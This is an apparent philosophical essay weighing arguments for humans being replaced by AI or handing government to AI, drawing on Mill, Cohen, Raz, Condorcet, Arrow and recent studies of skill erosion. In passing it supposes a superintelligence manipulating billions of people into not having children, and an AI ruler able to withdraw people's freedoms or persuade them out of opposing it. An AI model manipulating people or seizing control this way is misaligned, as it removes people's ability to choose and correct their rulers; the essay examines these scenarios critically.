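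People who believe in a further loss don't think a gentle process is enough. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy, but he thought that if everybody refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". It is less obvious what he would have said about replacement. Happy AIs could make up for the loss if it consists of all the happiness that future people would have had, but not if it is the loss of human life in particular.

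Torres points out that this disagreement is easy to miss, because some philosophers use "human" to include our descendants even if they aren't biological. Two people can both say they oppose human extinction while one of them is trying to build beings that would replace *Homo sapiens*.

### What would happen to our projects?

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to care about who comes after us that doesn't depend on adding up welfare. He argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. In a passage Torres quotes, he lists some of what would disappear with humanity, including graceful dancing, warm family celebrations and "hilarious jokes". He also thinks that if people knew extinction was coming soon, many would become despondent and lose interest in much of what gives their lives value.

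Many projects depend on people who aren't born yet. A cancer researcher may not expect to see a cure herself, but she hopes later patients will benefit. If there were no later patients, her work would lose much of its point.

This threatens Shiller's premise that we would lose comparatively little by being replaced. He says the last humans need not feel anguish or loneliness, since they would have each other and their artificial offspring. But if Scheffler is right, the losses would begin well before the last generation, with everyone whose work was meant for people who will now never be born, and nobody knows how great those losses would be.

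In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher turns Scheffler's idea into an argument for making AIs. Danaher agrees that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, but thinks that artificial beings could live them. This seems right for some projects. A mathematician might be delighted that AIs will still be working on her problem in a thousand years. The argument works less well for the cancer researcher, who wants people to live without cancer, because a world of machines would be free of cancer only by having no people in it.

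Replacement would be easier to bear if it were gradual. People could finish some projects and pass on others, and children who grew up among AIs might see them as natural heirs. But several generations would also have time to realise that some things, such as their families, were ending, and those things would end even if people had chosen to be replaced.

### Keeping what we already have

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of our relationship with it, and either way we care about more than how much value it contains. He also suggests we should accept some things as given rather than try to reshape everything.

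*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Jacob Nebel, 2021) quotes an example in which someone happily destroys a fine statue to make way for a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person has treated the statue as a mere container for beauty. Shiller's argument seems open to the same complaint, because he treats the Earth as a place to put welfare and asks which beings will hold the most.

Unlike Bernard Williams's appeal to loyalty, Cohen's argument doesn't favour humans just because they are our side. If a civilisation of conscious AIs already existed, the argument would give us a reason not to replace it with slightly happier humans.

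Nebel argues that we don't have reason to preserve everything that is valuable in itself. Pleasure is good in itself, but if you could exchange a pleasant sensation for a slightly better one, you would have no reason to keep the first. We also have no reason to make a sandcastle last forever. Cohen therefore needs to explain which valuable things we should preserve. Nebel suggests that they are the ones for which life can go well or badly. This clearly includes every person now alive, but it is much less clear that it includes the human species, because it's hard to see what could be bad for a species beyond what is bad for its members. If Nebel is right, a replacement that let all living people finish their lives might preserve everything we have this kind of reason to preserve.

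Travis Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the case for preservation on the pain of losing things we have become attached to. This would make slow replacement easier to defend than sudden replacement, since later generations might be as attached to AIs as we are to each other. But if Cohen is right that we should value humanity as the particular thing it is, going slowly doesn't help, because humanity is still lost in the end.

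In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Jonathan Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) say they don't think Cohen's view supports a sweeping objection to technologies that would improve human beings. They say it may even favour enhancements that preserve what is valuable about us, but accept that it may limit how we pursue them. Their conclusion suggests a compromise, which is to cure ageing and reduce cruelty in the species we already have. Shiller rejects this as too difficult.

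A consequentialist might try to account for Cohen's point by giving old things extra value. Reuben Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's examples. Humanity has a long history, and AIs that replaced it would start with very little. But if history is just another kind of value, a large enough gain in welfare could outweigh it.

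The same is true of Cohen's bias, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes his essay, describes as not absolute. In the invented example, his view gives us a good reason to refuse an increase in average welfare from 80 to 90. It's much less clear whether it would justify refusing a total eleven times as large. Someone who counts all those extra lives as a gain can accept everything Cohen says about the statue and still favour replacement.

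### Who has agreed to this?

Killing people to make room for happier beings would wrong them, even if it increased total happiness. Dietrich and Shiller both talk about what "we" should do, but nobody has asked the rest of humanity, and most people would surely say no. Shiller's argument explicitly doesn't justify an AI company making that decision for everyone.

A voluntary replacement would avoid this objection. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Torres cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who concludes that extinction wouldn't be wrong on this theory if it had no involuntary bad effects on people now alive. Majority agreement wouldn't meet this demanding condition, because a majority that chose extinction would impose it on parents who wanted grandchildren. Consent to extinction would also have to be more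 secure than consent to a government, because extinction, unlike the choice of a government, can't be reversed.

The consent would also have to be genuine. Torres mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to have a "superpower" of social manipulation. If it persuaded eight billion people not to have children, it would be hard to tell whether it had given them good arguments or manipulated them. An AI that stood to inherit the Earth would also have a conflict of interest.

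Shiller wants to devote land, energy and raw materials to artificial beings, which could put pressure on people without forcing anyone. If AIs could outbid people for these things, food and housing would become more expensive, and couples who wanted three children might decide they could afford only one. Each couple would have made a choice, but they wouldn't have consented to the end of humanity, and many would have chosen differently if homes had been cheaper.

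If people were free to refuse, replacement would probably never be complete. Torres notes that estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself range from about 150 to 40,000 people. The Amish, who have large families and little interest in computers, number several hundred thousand. As long as they or any similar group kept having children, humanity would survive, and anyone who wanted it to end would have to persuade them, wait for them to change their minds or stop requiring their consent.

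## If AI governed better, why keep humans in office?

Eric Dietrich and Derek Shiller ask people to let others replace them. Scott Alexander asks much less of them in "Against Against Handover" (October 2026). In the handover he finds plausible, people survive, their interests come first, and AI governs because it would do so better than they can. Since Alexander agrees that humans matter, a critic can't answer him by insisting on it.

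Parekh reports Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies holds some version of this view, as does a higher share of the people in core roles inside them. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the estimate is an impression, not a survey result. Some people who hold the view welcome a benevolent superintelligence, while others are resigned to it. A man who builds AI at one of the companies told Teslo that it wasn't the outcome he preferred but was much better than everybody dying.

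### Government as a service

In comparing legislators with refuse collectors, Alexander treats the state as a provider of services, such as catching burglars, enforcing contracts and paying pensions. If that is what the state is for, then making laws is one more service, and once AI does it better, insisting on human lawmakers means accepting worse laws.

Many people would insist on human rulers even if AI governed better, and Alexander compares this preference to nationalism. Manuel Quezon, who campaigned for the Philippines' independence from the United States, said he preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. He was willing to accept worse schools and hospitals for other people in order to have Filipino rulers. If a farmer would have lived longer under American officials, it isn't obvious why he should have been glad to be governed by Filipinos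 instead.

Nationalism covers very different attitudes, though. A Londoner who won't vote for an able candidate for mayor because her parents came from Pakistan is prejudiced. But an Indian in 1930 could object to the British viceroy without being prejudiced, because the viceroy answered to London and Indians couldn't dismiss him. That would have been just as bad if he had been born in Delhi.

An AI ruler that people could elect and vote out four years later would be more like the mayor, and refusing even to consider it would look rather like the Londoner's prejudice. If they could never remove it, it would be more like the viceroy, and they would have the Indian's complaint.

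### From Kemalist AI to God

Alexander describes five models of AI rule: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh draws them as stops on a slider that starts with today's human government.

"Kemalist" comes from Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. For decades Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of his secular constitution. Elected politicians governed, but when the generals thought they had strayed too far from it, the army removed them and later returned power to civilians. An AI in the army's place would leave ordinary politics to people and step in only to protect the system. This is the mildest of the five, but it may not seem mild to the politicians it removes. After the coup of 1960, the new regime hanged the elected prime minister, Adnan Menderes. In a Kemalist system, whoever decides when the constitution is in danger can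 override every other decision.

President Claude would be an AI holding an existing office. If the rest of the constitution stayed the same, courts could strike down its orders, the legislature could reject its budget, and voters could replace it.

Alexander's Parliament of Angels would have many AIs govern instead of one. Whether or not he intended it, the name recalls James Madison, who wrote in 1788 that if angels governed men, government would need no controls. In Alexander's model, the AIs are the angels. Madison concluded that a country should design its constitution for politicians who aren't angels, and that still seems wise until someone can tell which AIs are angels.

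A night-watchman state, the kind Robert Nozick defended in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. An AI night watchman comes further along the slider than an AI president, perhaps because it would control the use of force, and a president without soldiers could do little to stop it. It sounds less drastic because it would leave people to run their own schools, churches and businesses.

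In the God model, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, without giving it a defined role. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was aligned, and finds it hard to see what part most people's consent would play.

The argument from services supports President Claude much better than it supports God, because a president has a known job and voters could compare the AI's record with those of its human predecessors. Someone who hires a builder to mend the roof can tell whether it still leaks, but she has nothing to check his work against if she tells him to do whatever he likes with the house.

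### Does anyone have a right to rule badly?

Alexander's premise that people should judge governments by their results is much older than AI. Richard Arneson, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, defends a pure form of instrumentalism about democracy. In "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), he argues that nobody has a basic right to power over other people. A vote, unlike freedom of religion, gives a person some of that power. He concludes that political power should go wherever it produces the best results over time, including the protection of people's rights. Arneson supports democracy because he thinks it does better than the available alternatives, so a better alternative would change his mind.

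Pure instrumentalism has the awkward consequence that we should prefer a military junta to an elected parliament if the junta would govern very slightly better. An instrumentalist can reply that juntas have a dreadful record, but this only means that the case is unlikely to come up.

The case for AI rule also challenges people who think the vote is valuable in itself. Suppose human health ministers make mistakes that kill 10,000 patients a year, and an AI minister would avoid them. Anyone who wants to keep the human minister has to say that having a human in the job is worth 10,000 lives a year. Perhaps it's worth something, but few people would want to justify those deaths to the patients' families. This is the most persuasive form of the case for AI rule, because it depends only on whether human government is worth the harm it causes, and not on a charge of prejudice.

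Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, argues that citizens have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions. "The Right to a Competent Electorate" (2011) starts with juries. If jurors in a murder trial ignore the evidence and toss a coin, the defendant has a serious complaint even if the verdict happens to be right, because the jurors are using force against him without taking care. Brennan argues that voters do something similar when they choose governments that tax, imprison and go to war. He uses the right to competent decisions to defend giving more political power to people who know more.

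Brennan holds that incompetence disqualifies people from power, not that competence entitles anyone to it. His argument therefore doesn't give citizens a right to the most competent ruler available. A defendant with a careless jury has a right to a careful one, but he has no right to be tried by the cleverest person available, and that person has no right to try him. David Estlund makes a related objection to rule by experts when he asks what makes the expert the boss. So if human legislators are competent enough, Brennan's principle gives no one a right to an AI legislature, however much better it might be.

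But standards of competence tend to rise. Surgeons in 1830 ordinarily didn't wash their hands, but a surgeon who didn't today would lose his licence. If AI could reliably show a parliament which bills would fail, a parliament that passed them without checking might start to seem like the jury with the coin. That is a good argument for making legislators consult AI, but it would be an argument for replacing them only if they kept ignoring advice they had good reason to trust.

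### Authority as help

Joseph Raz, who taught legal philosophy at Oxford, developed a theory of authority that suits the case for AI rule well. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that authority is normally justified by how it serves the people under it. Parents already have a reason not to poison their children. A food agency knows far more than they do about which additives are dangerous, so they will protect their children better by obeying its rules than by testing sweets at home. For Raz, this gives the agency authority over them. Its ruling replaces their own judgement, because they would lose the benefit of its knowledge if they reopened the question every time they went shopping.

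On this theory, a government's authority can differ from person to person. Raz thinks an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety if she knows more about it than the government does. A superintelligent AI would know more than even the pharmacologist, so it could have wider authority than any human government has had.

Raz's theory limits AI rule. Many rules work by getting people to act together, as when everyone drives on the left, and Raz holds that only a body people actually follow can do this. On his view, a computer's traffic plan has no authority if everybody ignores it, however good it is.

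The other limit is that it is better for people to decide some matters themselves, even if they decide less well. An AI might choose spouses more successfully than people do, measured by how many couples stay together. Most people would still want to choose their own, and Raz's condition explains why the AI's success rate would give it no authority over that choice.

Raz is talking about individuals, but something similar may be true of countries. A nation gains nothing by working out for itself how much arsenic is safe in drinking water, but it may have good reason to decide for itself how to commemorate a civil war, because that decision is worth more if the people who fought, or their children, make it. A supporter of the God model could answer that a wise AI would notice this and leave the decision to them. The AI would then govern less than the model's name suggests, and people would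 decide some things only because the AI let them.

### When a crowd beats an expert

The argument so far has assumed that a sufficiently good AI would decide better than a large number of ordinary people. The jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose that a question has one right answer, that each voter is more likely than not to find it, and that the voters' mistakes are independent, so that one person's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. Then a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

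If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

The effect also holds for voters who are barely more accurate than a coin flip. If each is right 51% of the time, a majority vote among 1,001 of them is right about 74% of the time, and among 10,001 about 98%. An AI adviser that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than the smaller group, less accurate than the larger one, and about as accurate as a group of 4,100.

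The voters could also listen to the adviser. If they all simply do what it recommends, they will be right exactly as often as it is. That helps the smaller group, but the larger group falls from 98% to 90%, so excellent advice has made it worse. The larger group does better if it treats the advice as a block of votes. When errors are independent, the best weight for an opinion is proportional to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

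Adviser: ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20

Voter: ln(0.51 / 0.49) ≈ 0.04

The adviser should therefore count for about 55 votes.

| Voters | Majority vote alone | Everyone obeys the adviser | Adviser has 55 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 90% | 99% |

The larger group does best if it keeps voting and gives the AI 55 votes, odd as that would look in a constitution.

Real voters aren't independent, however. They watch the same broadcasts and share the same misconceptions. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, Americans have guessed on average that foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when it has long taken around 1%. Suppose that on one question in five, everybody takes their opinion from a single source, which is itself right 51% of the time. Each voter is as reliable as before, but the majority of 10,001 does much worse:

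0.8 × 97.7% + 0.2 × 51% ≈ 88%

That is slightly below the adviser's accuracy. A shared bias does even more damage. If each voter is right only 49% of the time, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and with 10,001 voters the majority is right about 2% of the time.

The same problem affects a parliament of AIs. If 1,001 AIs were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would practically never be wrong. But copies of one model have had the same training, so if one learned something false about inflation from it, the others did too. A majority vote among them can remove random slips but not an error they all share, so 1,001 copies may be little better than one. Models from different companies would help more, though they also learn from much of the same text. Human voters may be worth keeping partly because they make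 different mistakes from AIs.

### Better at what?

The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, and AI already matches the best people on many of these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Most of these AI forecasters are specialised systems, but Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

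A government needs a different kind of forecast, one that predicts what will happen *if* it passes a law. Alexander lists these conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are harder to check because the law either passes or it doesn't, and nobody sees the other outcome. But suppose AI learns to make them well.

Take a city that is deciding whether to allow six-storey buildings along a railway line where there are now houses and small blocks of flats. The numbers here are invented. The AI forecasts, correctly, how each group's finances will change every year if the city allows the buildings:

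| Group | Households | Change for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants across the city, who pay lower rents | 30,000 | +£500 | +£15 million |
| Homeowners beside the new buildings | 2,000 | −£5,000 | −£10 million |
| Poor tenants whose homes make way for them | 300 | −£10,000 | −£3 million |

Predicting whether the new flats will lower rents is expert work, and putting the question to a vote would waste people's time. The gains exceed the losses by £2 million a year, so an AI that only adds up the money will allow the buildings.

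But a resident could accept every number in the table and still say no. Losing £10,000 is a disaster for a poor family, and many of the tenants would hardly notice an extra £500. If she counts each pound those 300 families lose as two, the total becomes minus £1 million. Her neighbour agrees with her about the families but counts the homeowners' losses at half because he thinks they are rich, which raises the total to plus £4 million. A homeowner says that she bought her house under the old rules and the city has no right to change them, whatever the total is.

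Economists can estimate how much more a pound matters to a poor family than to a rich one, and an AI could estimate it better. That would help a city that wanted to maximise happiness, but it wouldn't settle whether the city should maximise happiness, protect its poorest residents or honour the expectations of people who relied on its rules.

The table also leaves out everyone who would move into the new flats, because they don't live in the city yet. Including them would probably make the total favour building. A council elected by current residents has a strong incentive to ignore them, while an AI instructed to serve humanity would count them, so the two could reach different decisions without either being wrong about housing.

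Some philosophers think that moral questions have right answers too, and Bentham's Bulldog wants AI rulers to be skilled at philosophy so that they can find them. Perhaps they could, but if an AI concluded that a poor family's pound counts for 1.7 times as much as a homeowner's, residents could never find out whether it was right, as they could with a forecast of rents for 2030.

A clever AI could reduce the disagreement. The gain is large enough to compensate everyone who loses and leave £2 million over, so the AI might propose a charge on the new flats to rehouse the 300 families. In *Rule by AI*, the blogger Koenfucius (2026) interviewed Claude about how it would govern, and Claude gave a similar answer, saying that many decisions can accommodate conflicting values if someone searches the options hard enough. AI has an advantage in this search because human councils get tired and stop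 looking. The city would still have to decide whether the homeowners deserve compensation as well.

In "A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence" (2020), the Norwegian political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra assumes that AI has become good at forming policy and considers five objections to letting it do so, including the loss of political participation and the lack of accountability. He concludes that none of them defeats the idea, as long as there are mechanisms for control and backup and humans still decide society's direction and fundamental goals.

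Sætra's division works well when people can state a goal precisely. Voters could set a limit for air pollution, and an AI could find the cheapest way to meet it. The division works less well for the railway line. Every resident might vote for "affordable homes and fair treatment" and still disagree about the 300 families, since most people don't know how they would weigh these goals until they face a particular case. If the AI picks the weights, it is setting goals, and if residents vote on them, they are making much of the policy themselves.

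The AI also cannot always do what most people want, even if it knows what everyone wants. Suppose the city also has an empty plot. A third of the residents want flats most, then a park, then a school. Another third want the park most, then the school, then flats. The rest want the school most, then flats, then the park. Two thirds of the residents therefore prefer flats to the park, two thirds prefer the park to the school, and two thirds prefer the school to flats. Whatever the AI builds, two thirds of the residents would have preferred one particular alternative.

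The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a general problem. When there are three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too; the collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person's ranking always wins. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because no such method exists.

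The usual response is to ask how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. Residents who desperately want the school could then outweigh a larger number who slightly prefer the flats. But this requires a common scale for different people's feelings, and it gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Claude told Koenfucius that such calculations need everything in "one currency", and that people refuse to convert their values.

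Happiness is the obvious measure of whether AI governs better, but an AI could score very well on it while giving people a life they don't want. Koenfucius cites a recent poll in which a large majority rejected a blissful, carefree life as well-cared-for pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. Some of them might change their minds if they tried it.

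## What happens to human agency under a good AI ruler?

Some of the people who told pollsters they didn't want to live as well-kept pets might come to enjoy it. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought this was the trouble with kind and capable rulers. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he attacked the old saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot.

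### Mill's good despot

Mill grants, for the sake of argument, that the despot passes good laws, appoints honest officials and taxes people lightly. He points out that the despot would have to know what every office in every district was doing, with only twenty-four hours in the day. A superintelligent AI could get round this limit by running a copy of itself for each office. But Mill says his argument doesn't depend on the limit. Even if the despot could manage it all, the result would be "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people", and he asks what sort of human beings would grow up under it.

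He answers that few people take the trouble to think when their thinking can't change anything. They would still run their homes and businesses, and a few would do science for the love of it. But most would understand politics only as well as someone who has never held a tool understands carpentry. They would also stop caring about their country, because people come to care about things by doing something for them. They would put their energy into money and private amusements, and accept the government's bad decisions as they accept bad weather.

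Mill expects government to get worse too, because he thinks its quality depends above all on the qualities of the people it governs. He says that Augustus's mild rule left the Romans too tame to rebel against his successor, Tiberius. This worry applies less to an AI that never dies and needs no human officials. If it stayed kind and competent forever, a passive people would go on being well governed, and Mill would have to object that their passivity was bad in itself. He does think this, since he counts the improvement of the people as the main part of good government.

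Mill's historical evidence is poor. He contrasts the free peoples of Greece and Rome with an "Oriental" condition that he takes to be stagnant. He had also spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled millions of Indians without giving them a vote. But his psychological claim doesn't depend on this history, and researchers can now test part of that claim.

### Does judgement decay without use?

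Several experiments have given people AI help and then taken it away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with the AI, but once it was gone they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI gets people used to instant answers, so they miss the experience of working through difficult problems. This tendency to give up is closer to what Mill predicted than the drop in performance is.

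The effect of AI on learning depends partly on how it teaches. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better in mathematics practice, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

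*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this research and includes a much larger study by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 secondary-school students in China. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so other differences could explain some of the fall.

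Students may simply fail to learn a skill, whereas Mill was also worried about people losing one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured this directly in doctors. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They counted only colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI:

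| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

If the patients in both periods were alike, doctors missed an adenoma in about one more patient in every 17. But the patients may have differed, and the season changed too, so this is a warning sign rather than proof.

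Other results are weaker or point the other way. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. But people who are bad at puzzles probably ask for more help, which may explain why they did worse. *Epistemic Transfer* cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill, and it cautions that the recent experiments don't establish lasting damage.

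There is fairly good evidence that AI help can leave people worse at a task soon afterwards, but much less evidence about its effects over years. None of these studies tested political judgement. Many skills, such as doing long division by hand, can also be lost without it mattering.

If people lost the skill of judging a government, they would struggle to decide whether to keep trusting the AI. In the jury example, a large group of voters, each only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, outperformed an excellent adviser. If lack of practice made each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the group would do better to obey the AI, but its members would have no good way to notice if the AI started making bad decisions.

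A kind AI ruler might try to keep people in practice, as the chatbot did by giving students hints. But the students had a reason to practise, because they would have to sit an exam without the chatbot. If an AI ruler asked citizens to draft a budget every year and then ignored their drafts, Mill would expect most of them to stop bothering.

### Whose future is it?

Even if the AI solves this problem and everyone's judgement stays sharp, people would still lose their part in deciding what happens to them. Teslo writes that the handover its supporters hope for would make people "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer choose. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that reducing human agency is now, for the first time, a stated goal of technology. That is a little unfair to supporters of handover, who mostly think safety and good government are worth the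 loss of agency. But accepting that loss is still very different from what the hackers of the 1970s wanted.

Does it matter who makes a decision, if it is a good one? In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude to improve the record for finishing the video game Pokémon Blue using software-assisted play. The friend had never attempted the game this way, but had a world record after a couple of days of prompting. Zhou's reaction was "I don't want this." A speedrun is a good test case because it has no practical use, and most of the value of a record therefore lies in somebody having worked out how to set it.

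Clean water is just as good whoever designed the pipes, so an AI ruler could run the water supply without much loss. But some of what a country does would lose its meaning if the country hadn't decided to do it. When the West German chancellor Willy Brandt knelt at the memorial to the Warsaw Ghetto in 1970, the gesture mattered because a German leader had chosen to make it. It would have lost that meaning if he had been following instructions from an AI that had calculated that kneeling would improve relations with Poland.

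Zhou also makes the more ambitious argument that perfect alignment is impossible, because no complex mind is fully aligned even with itself. People and societies both have competing wishes, so there is no single human will for an AI to carry out. Any permanent settlement would leave permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. His daughter was about to be born when he wrote "I do not consent," and he didn't want her to grow up in a future that someone else had designed.

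But human governments also have to choose between competing wishes, and they disappoint people every day. A patient AI might distribute the disappointments more fairly. The important part of Zhou's argument is permanence. A party that loses an election can try again in a few years, but people who lost under an AI ruler could only hope that it changed its decision.

Zhou's argument also makes it harder to say what people would lose. If a nation has no single will, then millions of citizens shape its future, and each has only a small influence. That influence may still be worth having, but it is much less than "self-determination" suggests.

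### Being needed

Teslo finds that people in San Francisco almost take the permanent loss of human work for granted, yet have no satisfying explanation of how we would stay useful to one another. Mill thought that even within families, affection depends on what people freely do for each other. If a machine always nursed your mother better than you could, you might visit her just as often but feel that the visits mattered less.

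According to an Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes, Elon Musk recently repeated his view that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors". Owners usually love their Labradors, so someone can be useless and still be loved. But most adults also want somebody to depend on them.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that talk of "superhuman" AI encourages people to forget what they value in each other. At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, conscious self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. If people were devices for solving problems, a faster device would make them obsolete, but Vallor thinks this description leaves out most of what makes people matter, such as their ability to feel joy, fear and love.

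Vallor is too confident that AI is "dark inside", which is still an open question. The word "superhuman" can also be harmless, and an AI could be a superhuman legislator in the same sense that a crane has superhuman strength. But her argument does help with Teslo's question, because some of what people need from each other has to come from a particular person. An apology from your brother, for example, has to come from him, even if an AI could write a more graceful one.

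Most people, however, are useful in more ordinary ways. A bus driver can be replaced, but forty passengers still need her to turn up. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied how the villagers used their free time and found that they did less of almost everything. Library loans fell by about half, although borrowing had become free, and people took less interest in politics. The villagers were also very poor, which people presumably wouldn't be under a generous AI. Retired people with decent pensions often thrive, but they have careers to look back on and may have grandchildren to care for. No society has yet been both rich and permanently out of work, so it is hard to know whether the villagers or the retirees are the better comparison.

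AI doing people's work would cause this loss, whoever was in government. An elected parliament could let machines replace every nurse and teacher, and an AI ruler could reserve those jobs for humans. Much of the damage to skills would also happen without an AI ruler. Zhou complains that he keeps recognising Claude's style in conference slides, videos and emails, and nobody forced the people who made them to give up their own voices. Someone who fears these losses has an argument against how people use AI, and electing humans won't be enough to prevent them. Only the loss of a say in the future follows directly from AI rule.

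### How much say do people have now?

A defender of handover can reply that most people would hardly notice the difference. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Giving up that chance in return for better hospitals seems an excellent trade, and people living under a cruel dictatorship would have even less to lose.

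Voting in a national election is the least effective form of political agency most people have. One juror out of twelve can stop a conviction, and one determined parent can change what a school board does. Mill valued this kind of service because it makes people weigh interests other than their own. An AI ruler could keep juries and school boards, but if it could correct all their mistakes, the people on them would soon realise they were only advising it.

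Having little power now is also different from never being able to get any. In 1972, Spaniards and South Koreans lived under dictators, but their children grew up to choose their own governments. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), Teslo argues that a permanent handover could prevent later generations from shaping their own choices. That is a strong reason against a permanent handover but a weaker one against a temporary handover, especially for people whose present rulers are torturing them.

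### Would people be freer in private?

The defender can also say that politics is a small part of life. A woman who works two jobs and cares for her father at night could study, travel or leave a bad marriage if an AI government gave her money, time and good care for him. That would give her far more control over her life than a vote ever has. Mill looks down on people who devote themselves to the "amusement and ornamentation" of private life, but she might reasonably want to try such a life.

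This seems to me the defenders' best reply, because it counts agency on their side as well.

But the rules determine how far her private freedom extends, including whether she can teach her children at home, open a noisy workshop or take a risky drug. A kind AI would presumably leave her plenty of room, but she would have no say in the limits.

Good advice could also shrink her private freedom, even if no rules restricted it. If the AI always correctly predicted which job, flat or boyfriend would suit her best, ignoring it would start to feel foolish. Zhou says that people should never give up control of their own minds, but a person could give up that control one sensible decision at a time. This could happen under a human government too, so it is mainly a reason to be careful with AI advisers.

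### Could the AI leave choices to people?

The obvious solution is to tell the AI to let people decide things for themselves. Mill considers a despot who does this by allowing a free press, local self-government and even elected councils, while keeping the final say. He agrees that this would remove many of the evils of despotism, because people would have a reason to think about public affairs again.

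Sooner or later, though, most of the people will disagree with the despot. If he gives way, Mill says, he has become a constitutional king. If he refuses, he must either crush the opposition or face a long conflict, which Mill expects him to lose. Even if he never interferes, the people hold their freedom "on sufferance", because he could take it back at any moment.

The designers of an AI ruler face the same choice. If it always gives way to the public, it is an adviser or a civil servant, and no handover has taken place. If it gives way only when it thinks the stakes are low, people will govern themselves only in matters the AI considers unimportant. Mill's king would lose a long fight with his subjects, but a superintelligence probably wouldn't, and it might avoid the fight altogether by persuading them.

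James Hughes's *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026) applies a similar argument from the bioethicist Nick Agar to machine minds. Agar thought that radically enhanced humans far beyond our comprehension would threaten our autonomy even if they meant well, because we would still live under their rule. Political philosophers call this domination, meaning subjection to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it does.

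But Mill's test may be too strict. Until 1982, only the British Parliament could change important parts of Canada's constitution, yet Canadians had been governing themselves for decades. Britain's legal power mattered little because using it against Canada's wishes would have been politically unthinkable, and Canadians could have ignored the result. So people can govern themselves by permission if whoever grants it can't realistically withdraw it. A superintelligent AI that controlled the police and the power stations could withdraw it at any time, and only the AI's own good character would prevent that.

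Mill allows one exception, for a temporary dictator who uses his power to remove whatever prevents a nation from being free. His example is Solon, who reformed the laws of Athens and, according to ancient writers, then left the city for ten years. Mill also thinks that any real education makes people want to run their own affairs, so a kind AI that taught its subjects well would make them want their power back. Zhou hopes that if anyone gives a machine the pen that writes humanity's story, it will "hand the pen right back". To govern themselves again, people would also have to be able to keep the power the machine returned.

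## Could an AI government be legitimate and accountable?

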